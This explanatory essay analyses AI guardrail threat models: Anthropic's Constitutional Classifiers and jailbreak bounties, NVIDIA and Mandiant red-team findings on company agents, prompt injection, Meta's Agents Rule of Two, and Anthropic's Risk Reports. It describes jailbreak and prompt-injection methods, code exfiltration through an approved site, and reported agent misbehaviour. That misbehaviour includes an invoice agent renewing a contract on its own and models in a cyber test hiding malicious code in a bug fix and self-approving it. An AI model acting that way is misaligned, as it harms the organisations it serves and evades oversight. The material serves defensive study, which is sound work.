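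Anthropic keeps the specific weapons and routes secret to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. Its policy requires a compelling case that it has mapped the threats well enough. The public version of the deployment report addresses that requirement in one line: "Details of our threat models are internal only." Outsiders can check whether the guardrail follows from the stated threat, but not whether the list of threats is complete.

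To find out what such an attacker would need, Anthropic consulted the professional services firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and experts at a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It learned that the processes require a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have bottleneck steps. It concluded that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The rest of the argument depends on this conclusion, which is based on expert judgement, without published data. Anthropic says it has no confident view on how likely a quicker route is.

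Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the attacker would need a jailbreak that kept working from one question to the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the guardrail, gives three conditions for serious help. The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and its answers must be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, provided it does not make the model much less capable, as many jailbreaks do.

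The paper illustrates the argument with a simple model of a process that has *N* steps in a row. From their most successful red teamer's results, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. If partial answers are useless and the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers at every step is 0.6ᴺ:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%, and 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

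With a universal jailbreak, the chance at each step would be close to 1, and the attacker would probably get through all twenty.

This calculation favours the defence, because an attacker does not need AI for steps he can learn from a textbook. If only one step holds him back, *N* is 1 and his chance is 60%. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, and it cannot show how many steps of a real process require AI.

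Anthropic also had to decide how strong the protection should be. Its policy requires it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which it interprets as identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It sets no numerical target because it thinks nobody can yet ground the probability of such an attack in real-world statistics. All the threats in scope would be catastrophic, so Anthropic ranks them by likelihood rather than impact. This is reasonable, but the detailed grounds for the estimates are in the internal version.

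### How written rules become a classifier

The main control is a pair of classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's output. Both are language models that Anthropic trained to block a narrow class of content. Anthropic does not intend them to stop someone from learning a single common fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

Training starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For Claude Opus 4, the rules described prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses in between that could be legitimate but are relevant to the threat. An example constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

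A language model without safety training, known as a helpful-only model, then writes requests and answers in every category. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red team adds new attacks. The engineers mix in harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it. According to Sharma and colleagues, the permitted categories are essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

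When the threat model changes, the engineers can edit the constitution's rules, generate new examples and retrain. The constitution therefore serves as the guardrail's requirements, which a biosecurity expert can read and correct without knowing how to code.

The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete, because users see the text as Claude writes it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. It cannot take back text that the user has already seen, so one high score settles the matter. The engineers train the classifier accordingly, using the highest score so far as its prediction at token *t*:

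*P*(*t*) = max[*s*(1), *s*(2), …, *s*(*t*)],

where *s* is the score at each token. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, so they begin with the individual scores and shift to the maximum gradually.

### What surrounds the classifiers

Slower and more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. This offline monitoring helps Anthropic estimate how often attacks get past the live classifiers and how often those classifiers block harmless content, but it cannot stop an answer. Organisations can apply for an exemption if the classifiers would obstruct their legitimate work. Staff check that the applicant is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage rules, and they continue to monitor the applicant's use.

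Anthropic also prepares for successful attacks. It pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations, and engineers retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 red-team prompts, split in half by date. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one or two hours to evaluate, although deploying it can take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining.

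Rapid response suits this threat model because the attacker needs months of help, and a jailbreak that stops working after a week doesn't give him enough time. It is less effective against an attacker who needs only an afternoon, since he may finish before anyone notices.

Anthropic lists seven ways an attacker might still obtain harmful help. They can be set out like a threat register.

| How the attacker gets help | Main obstacle | Anthropic's judgement |
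|---|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers, bug bounty, rapid response | Most important threat; jailbreak available one day in five to ten, or less |
| Finds a universal jailbreak himself | Others are likely to find and report it first | Unlikely |
| Buys a secret universal jailbreak | Few sellers and buyers, risk of detection | Unlikely |
| Exploits a trusted user's exemption | Vetting, monitoring, security rules for trusted users | Unlikely |
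| Steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | ASL-3 security controls | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers |
| Uses a stolen model that someone else has released | The same controls, and action to shut the copy down | Unlikely |
| Asks questions on seemingly harmless topics | Classifiers trained to recognise the purpose | Unlikely |

The published trials mainly concern the first two rows, because they measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. For the other rows, readers have Anthropic's description of the controls and its opinion. The top row's figure of one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year, is also an expectation rather than a measurement.

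### A test and a price list for the same threat

The red team's task followed from the threat model. In the first trial, testers received ten questions about CBRN weapons and had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to all of them. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a helpful-only model. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for relevant detail as the helpful-only model's answers did.

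Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in that trial. That May, Anthropic (2025) announced a new bounty of up to $25,000 for testing an updated system before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The deployment report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that answer more questions in more detail. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who earned the top payment for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. It also planned to check whether universal jailbreaks were worth more on the black market, in which case it might have to pay more.

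Anthropic later changed its bounty to pay more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The change makes sense if attackers need dozens of answers, but it gives someone who finds a fully reliable way to get one dangerous answer less reason to report it. Anthropic will therefore learn less about narrow jailbreaks, which makes the bounty a poor way to check whether the threat model is wrong about them.

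### What the human trials found

| Trial | System under attack | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, 2024 | Prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet; ten questions | 183 active testers out of 405 invited; about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Chemical-weapons classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet; eight questions | 339 people passed the first question; about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight; one universal jailbreak |
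| Bounty for the successor system | Production version guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5; eight questions | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | One serious vulnerability; no universal jailbreak |

The estimate of 4,720 hours for the first trial has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail threshold, but none contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers also pooled each tester's reports, because a real attacker could combine several jailbreaks, and still no tester had more than six fully detailed answers.

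Anthropic did not count one apparent success because it traced the result to a fault in the software around the classifiers. In its deployment report, Anthropic takes the stricter view that such faults are real vulnerabilities. That is the better policy, since an attacker can benefit from a failure in either part.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website and apps, which was too much for a commercial product, so the improved version had to refuse far less. Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also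 increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The system held for the first five days, but four participants got answers to all eight questions during the last two. The company judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

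The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But they had only a week, while the attacker in the threat model has months.

Anthropic argues that even successful jailbreaks produced poorer answers. Jailbreak answers that passed averaged 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, against 7.0 for the unguarded, helpful-only model. The company writes that the helpful-only model's score was "consistently much higher", but the jailbreaks scored higher on one question, by 4.8 points to 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as an answer passed, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the gap is weak evidence of how much detail they could have obtained by continuing.

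Anthropic tested the quality of the answers more directly in a smaller experiment. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-search group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns that the result may not apply to other jailbreaks.

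### From chemistry questions to biology classifiers

The public demonstration tested classifiers that guard against chemical weapons misuse, but those on Claude Opus 4 guard against biological weapons misuse. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to wrongly refuse fewer requests. The company acknowledges these differences and says the deployed system may be less robust than the trials suggest.

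Anthropic ran automated tests on the version of the classifiers it planned to release. They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. They blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public sets about hazardous biology. Anthropic had not expected 100% on these sets, because both leave out the most dangerous questions.

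These results are encouraging, but like the email assistant's 300 attempts, they cover only known attacks.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 with less compute. Its classifiers judge each answer together with the request that led to it. This improved protection but increased compute by half, so the researchers split the work into two stages.

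The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. This costs almost nothing, so it can cover all traffic. When the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system calls on a separate classifier and combines the two scores:

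*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

A false alarm from the probe usually only triggers a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low. The probe and the second check work well together partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues used human red teaming to compare four versions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

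| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Classifier cost, earlier system = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

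Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. The company also announced an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure compares the new system with the research version of early 2025. The drop is about a third when the new system is compared with the separate classifiers in the table, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

The improvement in robustness is less certain, because it depends on a single event. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. The Poisson formula, which statisticians use for counts of rare events, gives the chance of finding one or none at that rate:

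*e*^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

So a system no better than the old one would have done this well about 12% of the time. The final version is probably more robust, but the trial alone does not show that. Anthropic also changed the bounty's payments and replaced four of the eight questions between the early and late trials.

The two-stage version gives another reason for caution. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version.

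### What the design leaves open

When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 measures, it said they do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. For other harms, such as fraud and harassment, Anthropic relies on Claude's ordinary safety training and its own usage rules. It also relied on these for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons while the classifiers covered only biology. The company accepts that its protection is weaker against routes to CBRN weapons that it did not study. The classifiers check text, so an agent that can act on other systems needs separate controls on its tools.

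Anthropic reviews the whole argument behind these choices at least once a year. If it learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, such as attackers now needing a shorter period of access, its Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The email assistant's governance entry has a similar review date and triggers. The deployment report does not quantify the remaining risk, which Anthropic has since assessed in separate risk reports.

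### What if a short conversation is enough?

The whole defence arguably depends on the assumption that attackers need the model's help for weeks or months. If a single session could produce a plan good enough to follow for months without the model, a narrow jailbreak might be enough, or a universal one that Anthropic repaired the next day. Anthropic raises this possibility itself and says it has "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis.

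Anthropic replies that someone with months to spend on a project would benefit far more from continuing advice than from one short exchange. It adds that the classifiers are meant to block all dangerous uses, including brief ones, and that most jailbreaks make the answers worse. But it concedes that protection against brief uses is harder to be sure of, and it does not think its policy requires strong assurance there.

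The classifiers can block the first dangerous question as well as the fiftieth, so they would still be useful if the assumption were false. The assumption matters more for what Anthropic tests, what it pays for and how quickly it must fix a jailbreak.

The argument about continuing advice is weaker, because brief help can be harmful even if prolonged help is more useful. In Anthropic's own virus experiment, novices using a model without guardrails wrote significantly better plans after at most 16 hours. The experiment did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans, but it shows that a model can give a novice useful help within days.

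The first bounty also suggests that narrow jailbreaks are easier to find than universal ones. For each of the ten questions, at least four reports contained an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and for the easiest question more than 30 did. These reports came from attacks on the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the answers were less useful than their scores imply. They may be right, but they did not test this on novices. Giving some novices a day with an unguarded model and others several weeks would test the assumption better than another search for universal jailbreaks.

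### What protects the current models

Constitutional Classifiers remain Anthropic's main published defence against this threat. The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, give testers free access to the company's latest and most advanced model with its current classifiers, but do not specify the classifier version.

The maximum payment is now $35,000, for a new jailbreak that is both universal and detailed. All the test questions are about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's permission to publish any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, so the public depends on the company to learn how well the current classifiers resist jailbreaks.

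## Where guardrails go in company AI agents

Anthropic's classifiers judge text, which suits a threat that consists of text. A company's agent can also do harm by acting, because it runs programs, moves files and sends messages, often with an employee's access rights. Some guardrails for agents also judge text: a classifier, an instruction in the prompt, or a second model that reviews the first one's plans. Others limit the agent's actions regardless of what the model outputs, through permissions, isolation from other systems, or a person's approval, as in the email assistant's approval rule.

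Red teams at the chipmaker NVIDIA and at Mandiant, a security firm that is part of Google Cloud, published findings on company AI agents in 2026. Both warn companies against relying on instructions to the model. But in one of Mandiant's tests, a limit on the agent's actions also failed, because it addressed the wrong threat.

### Four failures that NVIDIA found repeatedly

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, draws on six months of tests by the company's AI red team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When the testers exploited one, they typically found the same four failures.

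| Failure | Threat it leaves open | Control NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| No access control on the agent | Anyone on the internal network can use the agent's rights to do what he may not do himself | Only named users can reach the agent, and its permissions match those of the user |
| Tools that run arbitrary code | Someone who influences the model's output can take over the machine it runs on | No command tool if possible; otherwise a short list of permitted commands in an isolated environment |
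| No limit on outbound traffic | Data leaves the company, or an attacker connects directly to the machine | Block every outbound connection except those the task needs |
| Passwords and keys that the agent can read | An attacker obtains them and uses them elsewhere | Store them in a separate secrets manager, and issue short-lived credentials for one task |

Missing access control was the most common problem. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network, which made them confused deputies, as MAESTRO describes them. The email company removed a similar threat by making the assistant search with each employee's own permissions.

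NVIDIA considers running arbitrary code the highest-impact risk. Companies often give an agent a general command tool so they don't have to build a separate tool for each job, and then have a second model review the commands. This review is a weak safeguard because ordinary programming work, such as running tests or installing software, already involves running code, so the reviewer is likely to approve any command that looks like part of the job. Removing the command tool may not be enough, since other programs on the machine may run files the agent has written. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to let the agent write files only to a workspace from which nothing runs.

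The last two rows show why one control rarely covers a whole threat. When a company restricted outbound traffic, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their results less reliable. But they could still extract credentials from some agents through the chat window, which network restrictions do not cover. Only keeping the credentials away from the agent would have prevented that.

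NVIDIA puts access control first in its list of controls, ahead of isolation, even though it considers code execution the worst risk. This order makes sense for agents that employees reach by chat, which made up most of those NVIDIA tested, because access control reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack. It would do much less for the email assistant, because a stranger who sends a hostile email never needs to log in. An authorized employee brings the email to the model by asking for a summary. A company that mainly fears indirect prompt injection should give more weight to the controls further down NVIDIA's list.

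NVIDIA gives no failure rates, so readers cannot tell how many agents lacked access control. One of the isolation products it suggests is its own. The team's remarks about what slowed it down are probably the most useful part, because few companies can see that from the attacker's side.

### The approved site and the outside account

A limit on an agent's actions protects only against the threats its author had in mind. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a Mandiant test of an internal coding assistant that managed a company's code and the automated steps for testing and releasing it. The testers manipulated the assistant into copying sensitive internal code to an outside account they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The transfer went through because GitHub was on the company's approved list.

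The rule worked as written, and it might well have stopped a transfer to an unknown site. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so by approving the site, the company had in effect approved every account on it, including the testers'. The threat was that internal code would reach someone outside the company, and the rule could detect very little of that by checking the site's name.

If the company started from the threat, it would write a different rule and test it differently.

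| | Rule based on the site | Rule based on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Code goes to an unapproved site | Internal code reaches someone outside the company |
| Check | Is the site on the approved list? | Does the company own the receiving account, is the storage area private, and did the company issue the credentials? |
| If the answer is no | Block the transfer | Block the transfer until a named person approves it |
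| Red-team test | Try to send marked test code to an unapproved site | Try to send marked test code to an outside account on an approved site |

The old rule could pass its own test every time and still fail to block the threat. The new rule is harder to enforce because a simple network filter can usually identify the site a program contacts but not the account, which encryption hides. The company would need a gateway between the assistant and GitHub that holds the company's credentials and checks each destination. Developers who contribute to outside projects would also have to start asking for approval.

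Blocking outbound traffic, as NVIDIA advises, would not have prevented the transfer if the company's list of exceptions named whole sites. NVIDIA also recommends limiting the list to the specific resources a task requires, and a company that followed this strictly would have been safer. Listing all of GitHub is tempting, though, because the entry is short and nobody has to update it.

Mandiant's case was a test, but intruders have also used coding assistants to steal code. In its September report on AI risk, Mandiant (2026) describes a break-in at a software provider where the attacker took over a developer's session with an assistant. Malicious software then spread through about 100 internal code repositories and sent proprietary code out of the company. Mandiant's recommended controls, which resemble NVIDIA's, are to keep credentials where the assistant cannot read them and to make the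 developer's computer fetch outside software only through the company's own checked store.

The same mistake can occur without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is below the limit, so the payment passes every check. But renewing a contract is a legal commitment, and nobody gave the agent that task. OpenAI recommends checking who an agent is acting for and why, as well as whether its credentials are valid. A check on whose account received the code would have served the same purpose in the GitHub case.

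A rule can also check the right thing but rely on evidence that an attacker can change. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, describes how some companies used software that stopped confidential documents from leaving the company but recognised them by labels that an attacker could change. The owner of such a rule should check who can edit the information it depends on, and make sure that neither the agent nor its ordinary users can.

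Companies sometimes try to guard against threats that don't exist in their systems. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the March edition of its report, describes leaders who asked their security team to prevent theft of their AI model and poisoning of its training data. Their application sent its requests to another company's model, so it had no model to steal or training data to poison. A rough diagram of the application, which is all Shostack's opening question requires, would have shown them this. Meanwhile, Mandiant was finding plainer flaws in the products it examined, such as chat histories that developers had left in the browser's storage.

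### The case against relying on text filters

NVIDIA's red team most often sees a simpler defence than these, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that tells the model to avoid dangerous behaviour. Sometimes a second model checks the inputs or outputs. NVIDIA writes that neither measure closes any of the four gaps it identifies, because both rely on a language model for enforcement, and that model can be wrong or misled like the one it is supposed to restrain.

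Mandiant's consultants reached a similar view after testing a banking chatbot before its release. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, report that the chatbot relied on a conversation record that users could alter, which let the testers make unauthorized changes to accounts. Better wording in the prompt would have done little, since the model could not detect that the record was false. Daniels and Muneer recommend that the application verify the record with a cryptographic signature before the model sees it, and discard any user message that claims system authority.

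Published test results can make text filters look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. For a company choosing a filter, a low failure rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the filter will stop an attacker who studies it first.

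Permissions do not have this weakness. If the assistant has no permission to open the payroll folder, an email cannot give it access. Limits on action also help when nobody is attacking. A cap on the number of paid requests would have contained the accounting agent in the headline of Help Net Security's article. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in its models' reputation for good judgement, writes that "instructions alone are a weak defense". In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The company's policies block both changes. The agent can propose its repair but cannot add it to the finished product. It may still waste time or suggest something harmful, but a person sees the suggestion before it takes effect.

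### The Agents Rule of Two

A company cannot remove every permission, so it needs some way of deciding which ones to keep. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a design rule for this. Meta, the owner of Facebook, starts from one threat, in which an outsider uses prompt injection to make an agent steal private data or act against its user. It then names three properties that make the worst outcomes possible:

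- **A:** the agent processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check must approve the agent's actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

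To steal data, for example, an attacker has to get a hostile instruction into the agent (A), use it to reach data worth stealing (B) and have the agent send that data out (C). If any of the three is missing, the theft fails, even if the model tries to follow the instruction. The designer therefore doesn't need to estimate how often the model resists, an estimate that adaptive attackers make unreliable.

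Meta's main example is an email agent very similar to the invented company's. It has all three properties because it reads mail from strangers, has access to the employee's mailbox and can send messages. The designer can remove any one of these properties, but the drawbacks are quite different for each.

| Properties kept | Change to the email assistant | What the company loses | What could still go wrong |
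|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from new customers | An intruder takes over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | It works in a test environment without private data | Almost all of its value | Little of consequence |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the employee has checked the draft | Some speed | The employee approves without reading, or an intruder controls a trusted recipient's account |

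The company's approval rule is close to the bottom row, but it exempts known addresses, so email to a hacked supplier can go out without approval. The rule repeats the GitHub mistake on a smaller scale by checking the address when the threat depends on who reads the mail.

Requiring approval for all outside mail is the obvious fix, but it would take much more staff time than the present rule, which covers only unfamiliar addresses. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 outside messages a day, 200 of them to unfamiliar addresses, and each approval takes 15 seconds. The present rule takes 50 minutes of staff time a day across the company. Approving all outside mail would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than one full-time job. Reviewers might also check each message less carefully, given that Microsoft's red team got past human reviewers by sending them too many requests.

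A narrower rule would require fewer approvals. The server could record which emails the assistant opens during a session, and hold an outgoing message for approval if any of those emails was neither sent nor received by the recipient. An ordinary reply to the supplier would go out at once, but a reply written after the assistant had searched the rest of the mailbox would be held, even if the company had corresponded with the supplier for ten years. The rule does not depend on the model's judgement, and the red team can test it with the hacked-supplier attack that its first 300 attempts left out.

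A check on outgoing mail would not stop a malicious link in a summary, because no mail is sent. OpenAI makes the general point that approving a message does not undo an agent's access to sensitive data or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. Meta addresses a similar path in its example of a travel assistant, which may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources and none that it has composed itself. The email company could remove all links from summaries, and employees who needed one would open the original email.

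### Where the rule stops

Meta applies the rule to three other hypothetical agents. The travel assistant reads the web and has access to the customer's details, so a person confirms each booking or payment. A research assistant that browses freely has no access to private data beyond the request. An internal programming agent can change live systems, so it works only with material from authors the company has checked.

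The programming agent is the least convincing of the three, because its safety depends on the company's own material and staff being trustworthy. In several tests, according to Kutscher, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, Mandiant's team deceived someone to get into the company's network, then used AI tools the company had authorized to do the rest, including stealing data. Once an intruder has an employee's account, a filter on authorship may accept what the intruder writes. Property A should therefore cover more than text from the internet, at least for agents that can change important systems.

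An agent can also change its properties during a session. Meta describes one that starts by reading the internet with no access to internal systems. It then loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access, and it cannot switch back. Any hostile text it has read remains in its context, but can no longer make it send anything out. This preserves more of the agent's usefulness than a permanent ban, though the engineers must be sure they have closed every way out.

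Meta says the rule covers only the most severe results of prompt injection. It does not address an agent's own mistakes, false statements in its answers, or permissions broader than the job requires. For example, the email assistant could give a wrong meeting time under any of the three configurations.

### What filters do better

The strongest argument for judging text is that some text is itself harmful. A chatbot performs the same action whether it gives a distressed user a good answer or a cruel one, so permissions cannot separate the two. The same is true of answers to weapons questions, which is why Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers instead of a permission system. Even in an agent, a rule limiting who can receive messages does not prevent insults or mistakes in a message to an approved colleague.

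Filters also interrupt people less. Meta accepts that its rule fits some of the most attractive uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes other models will eventually give some of those approvals, though that would bring back the weakness the rule was designed to avoid. Meta presents this idea as research and for now prefers conventional controls and human approval. NVIDIA makes a smaller concession by including recent, more capable models as the last item on its list of controls. It says these models are harder to manipulate, but that an attacker with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of them.

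Monitoring involves a similar trade-off. DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* summarises research by Elastic, a security software vendor. Elastic advises companies to monitor what an approved AI tool does, since approval alone proves little. But blocking every unusual action could produce more alerts than staff can handle.

Most agents that read outside text and can act on it need both kinds of guardrail, and the email company's figures show what each contributes. Its test of the approval rule left room for up to 18 thefts a year from 1,825 hostile emails. Suppose the company adds a filter that stops 90% of hostile emails before they reach the model. If the filter and the approval rule fail independently, the bound falls to about 2 a year:

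1,825 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 1.8.

Now suppose the attackers learn to get past the filter, so that it stops only 10%:

1,825 × 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 16.

The filter is useful under ordinary conditions, but it loses nearly all of its benefit when somebody works around it. It is also optimistic to assume that the filter and the employee miss attacks independently, because an email that looks harmless to the filter may produce a draft that looks harmless to a busy employee.

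The register should therefore list the two controls separately. The approval rule needs a new test whenever someone changes the mail server or the list of trusted addresses. The filter's entry should give its measured failure rate, whether the attackers in the test had adapted to it, and the date of the next measurement. Mandiant found that regular threat modelling helps teams identify risks they cannot eliminate, so that leaders can accept them or pay for further controls. When the finance director makes that decision about forwarded mail, she should use the figure of 16 and treat the 2 as the best case, when attackers make little effort.

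## How Anthropic's risk reports account for remaining risk

The email company's finance director signs off on the remaining risk of one assistant, whereas Anthropic has to judge the remaining risk of all its models together, including those that only its staff use. Since February 2026 it has published its reasoning in Risk Reports, which are a detailed public example of the account that the people who sign off on risk need from a threat model.

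Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers four catastrophic risks. One is sabotage, in which a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it. Another is automated research so fast that it upsets the balance of power within or between countries. The other two are a model's help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its help with new ones that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

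For each risk, Anthropic describes the threat, the relevant models and what they can do, the mitigations and the evidence for them, and then gives an overall assessment. It considers marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems. It also considers absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. For example, if a rival already offers an equally capable model without classifiers, Anthropic's marginal risk may be small while the absolute risk is large.

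The ratings are in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers the period to July 15, changed several of them.

| Risk | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, which Anthropic now calls misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrects the February rating to low |
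| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, describes the rating for automated research as unchanged, but February's summary table lists it as "very low".

In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its new model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised its misalignment rating to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to rud.is, the main one was an evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute removed the normal safeguards and gave models internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source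 project and used a second account to approve the change.

Anthropic says its formal arguments probably still support "very low" and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The institute ran the tests in late July, after the period the report covers, so Anthropic could have left them for the next edition.

### The chemical and biological entry

The entry on known weapons starts with individuals or small groups with limited resources, the attackers Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop. In February, the entry covered two models. Claude Opus 4.6 knew a lot about biology and chemistry and had full ASL-3 protections. Claude Sonnet 4 knew noticeably less and had only the lighter ASL-2 protections, mainly channels for reporting weaknesses and training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's case for the models' safety therefore relies largely on Sonnet 4's limited abilities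 and Opus 4.6's safeguards.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic focuses mostly on publicly known universal jailbreaks, as it did in its 2025 deployment report, and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible.

This argument left out one way of reaching the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the attackers in this threat model. A software setting had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no reviewer received a warning.

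Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and red-team exercises for 378. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-team conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

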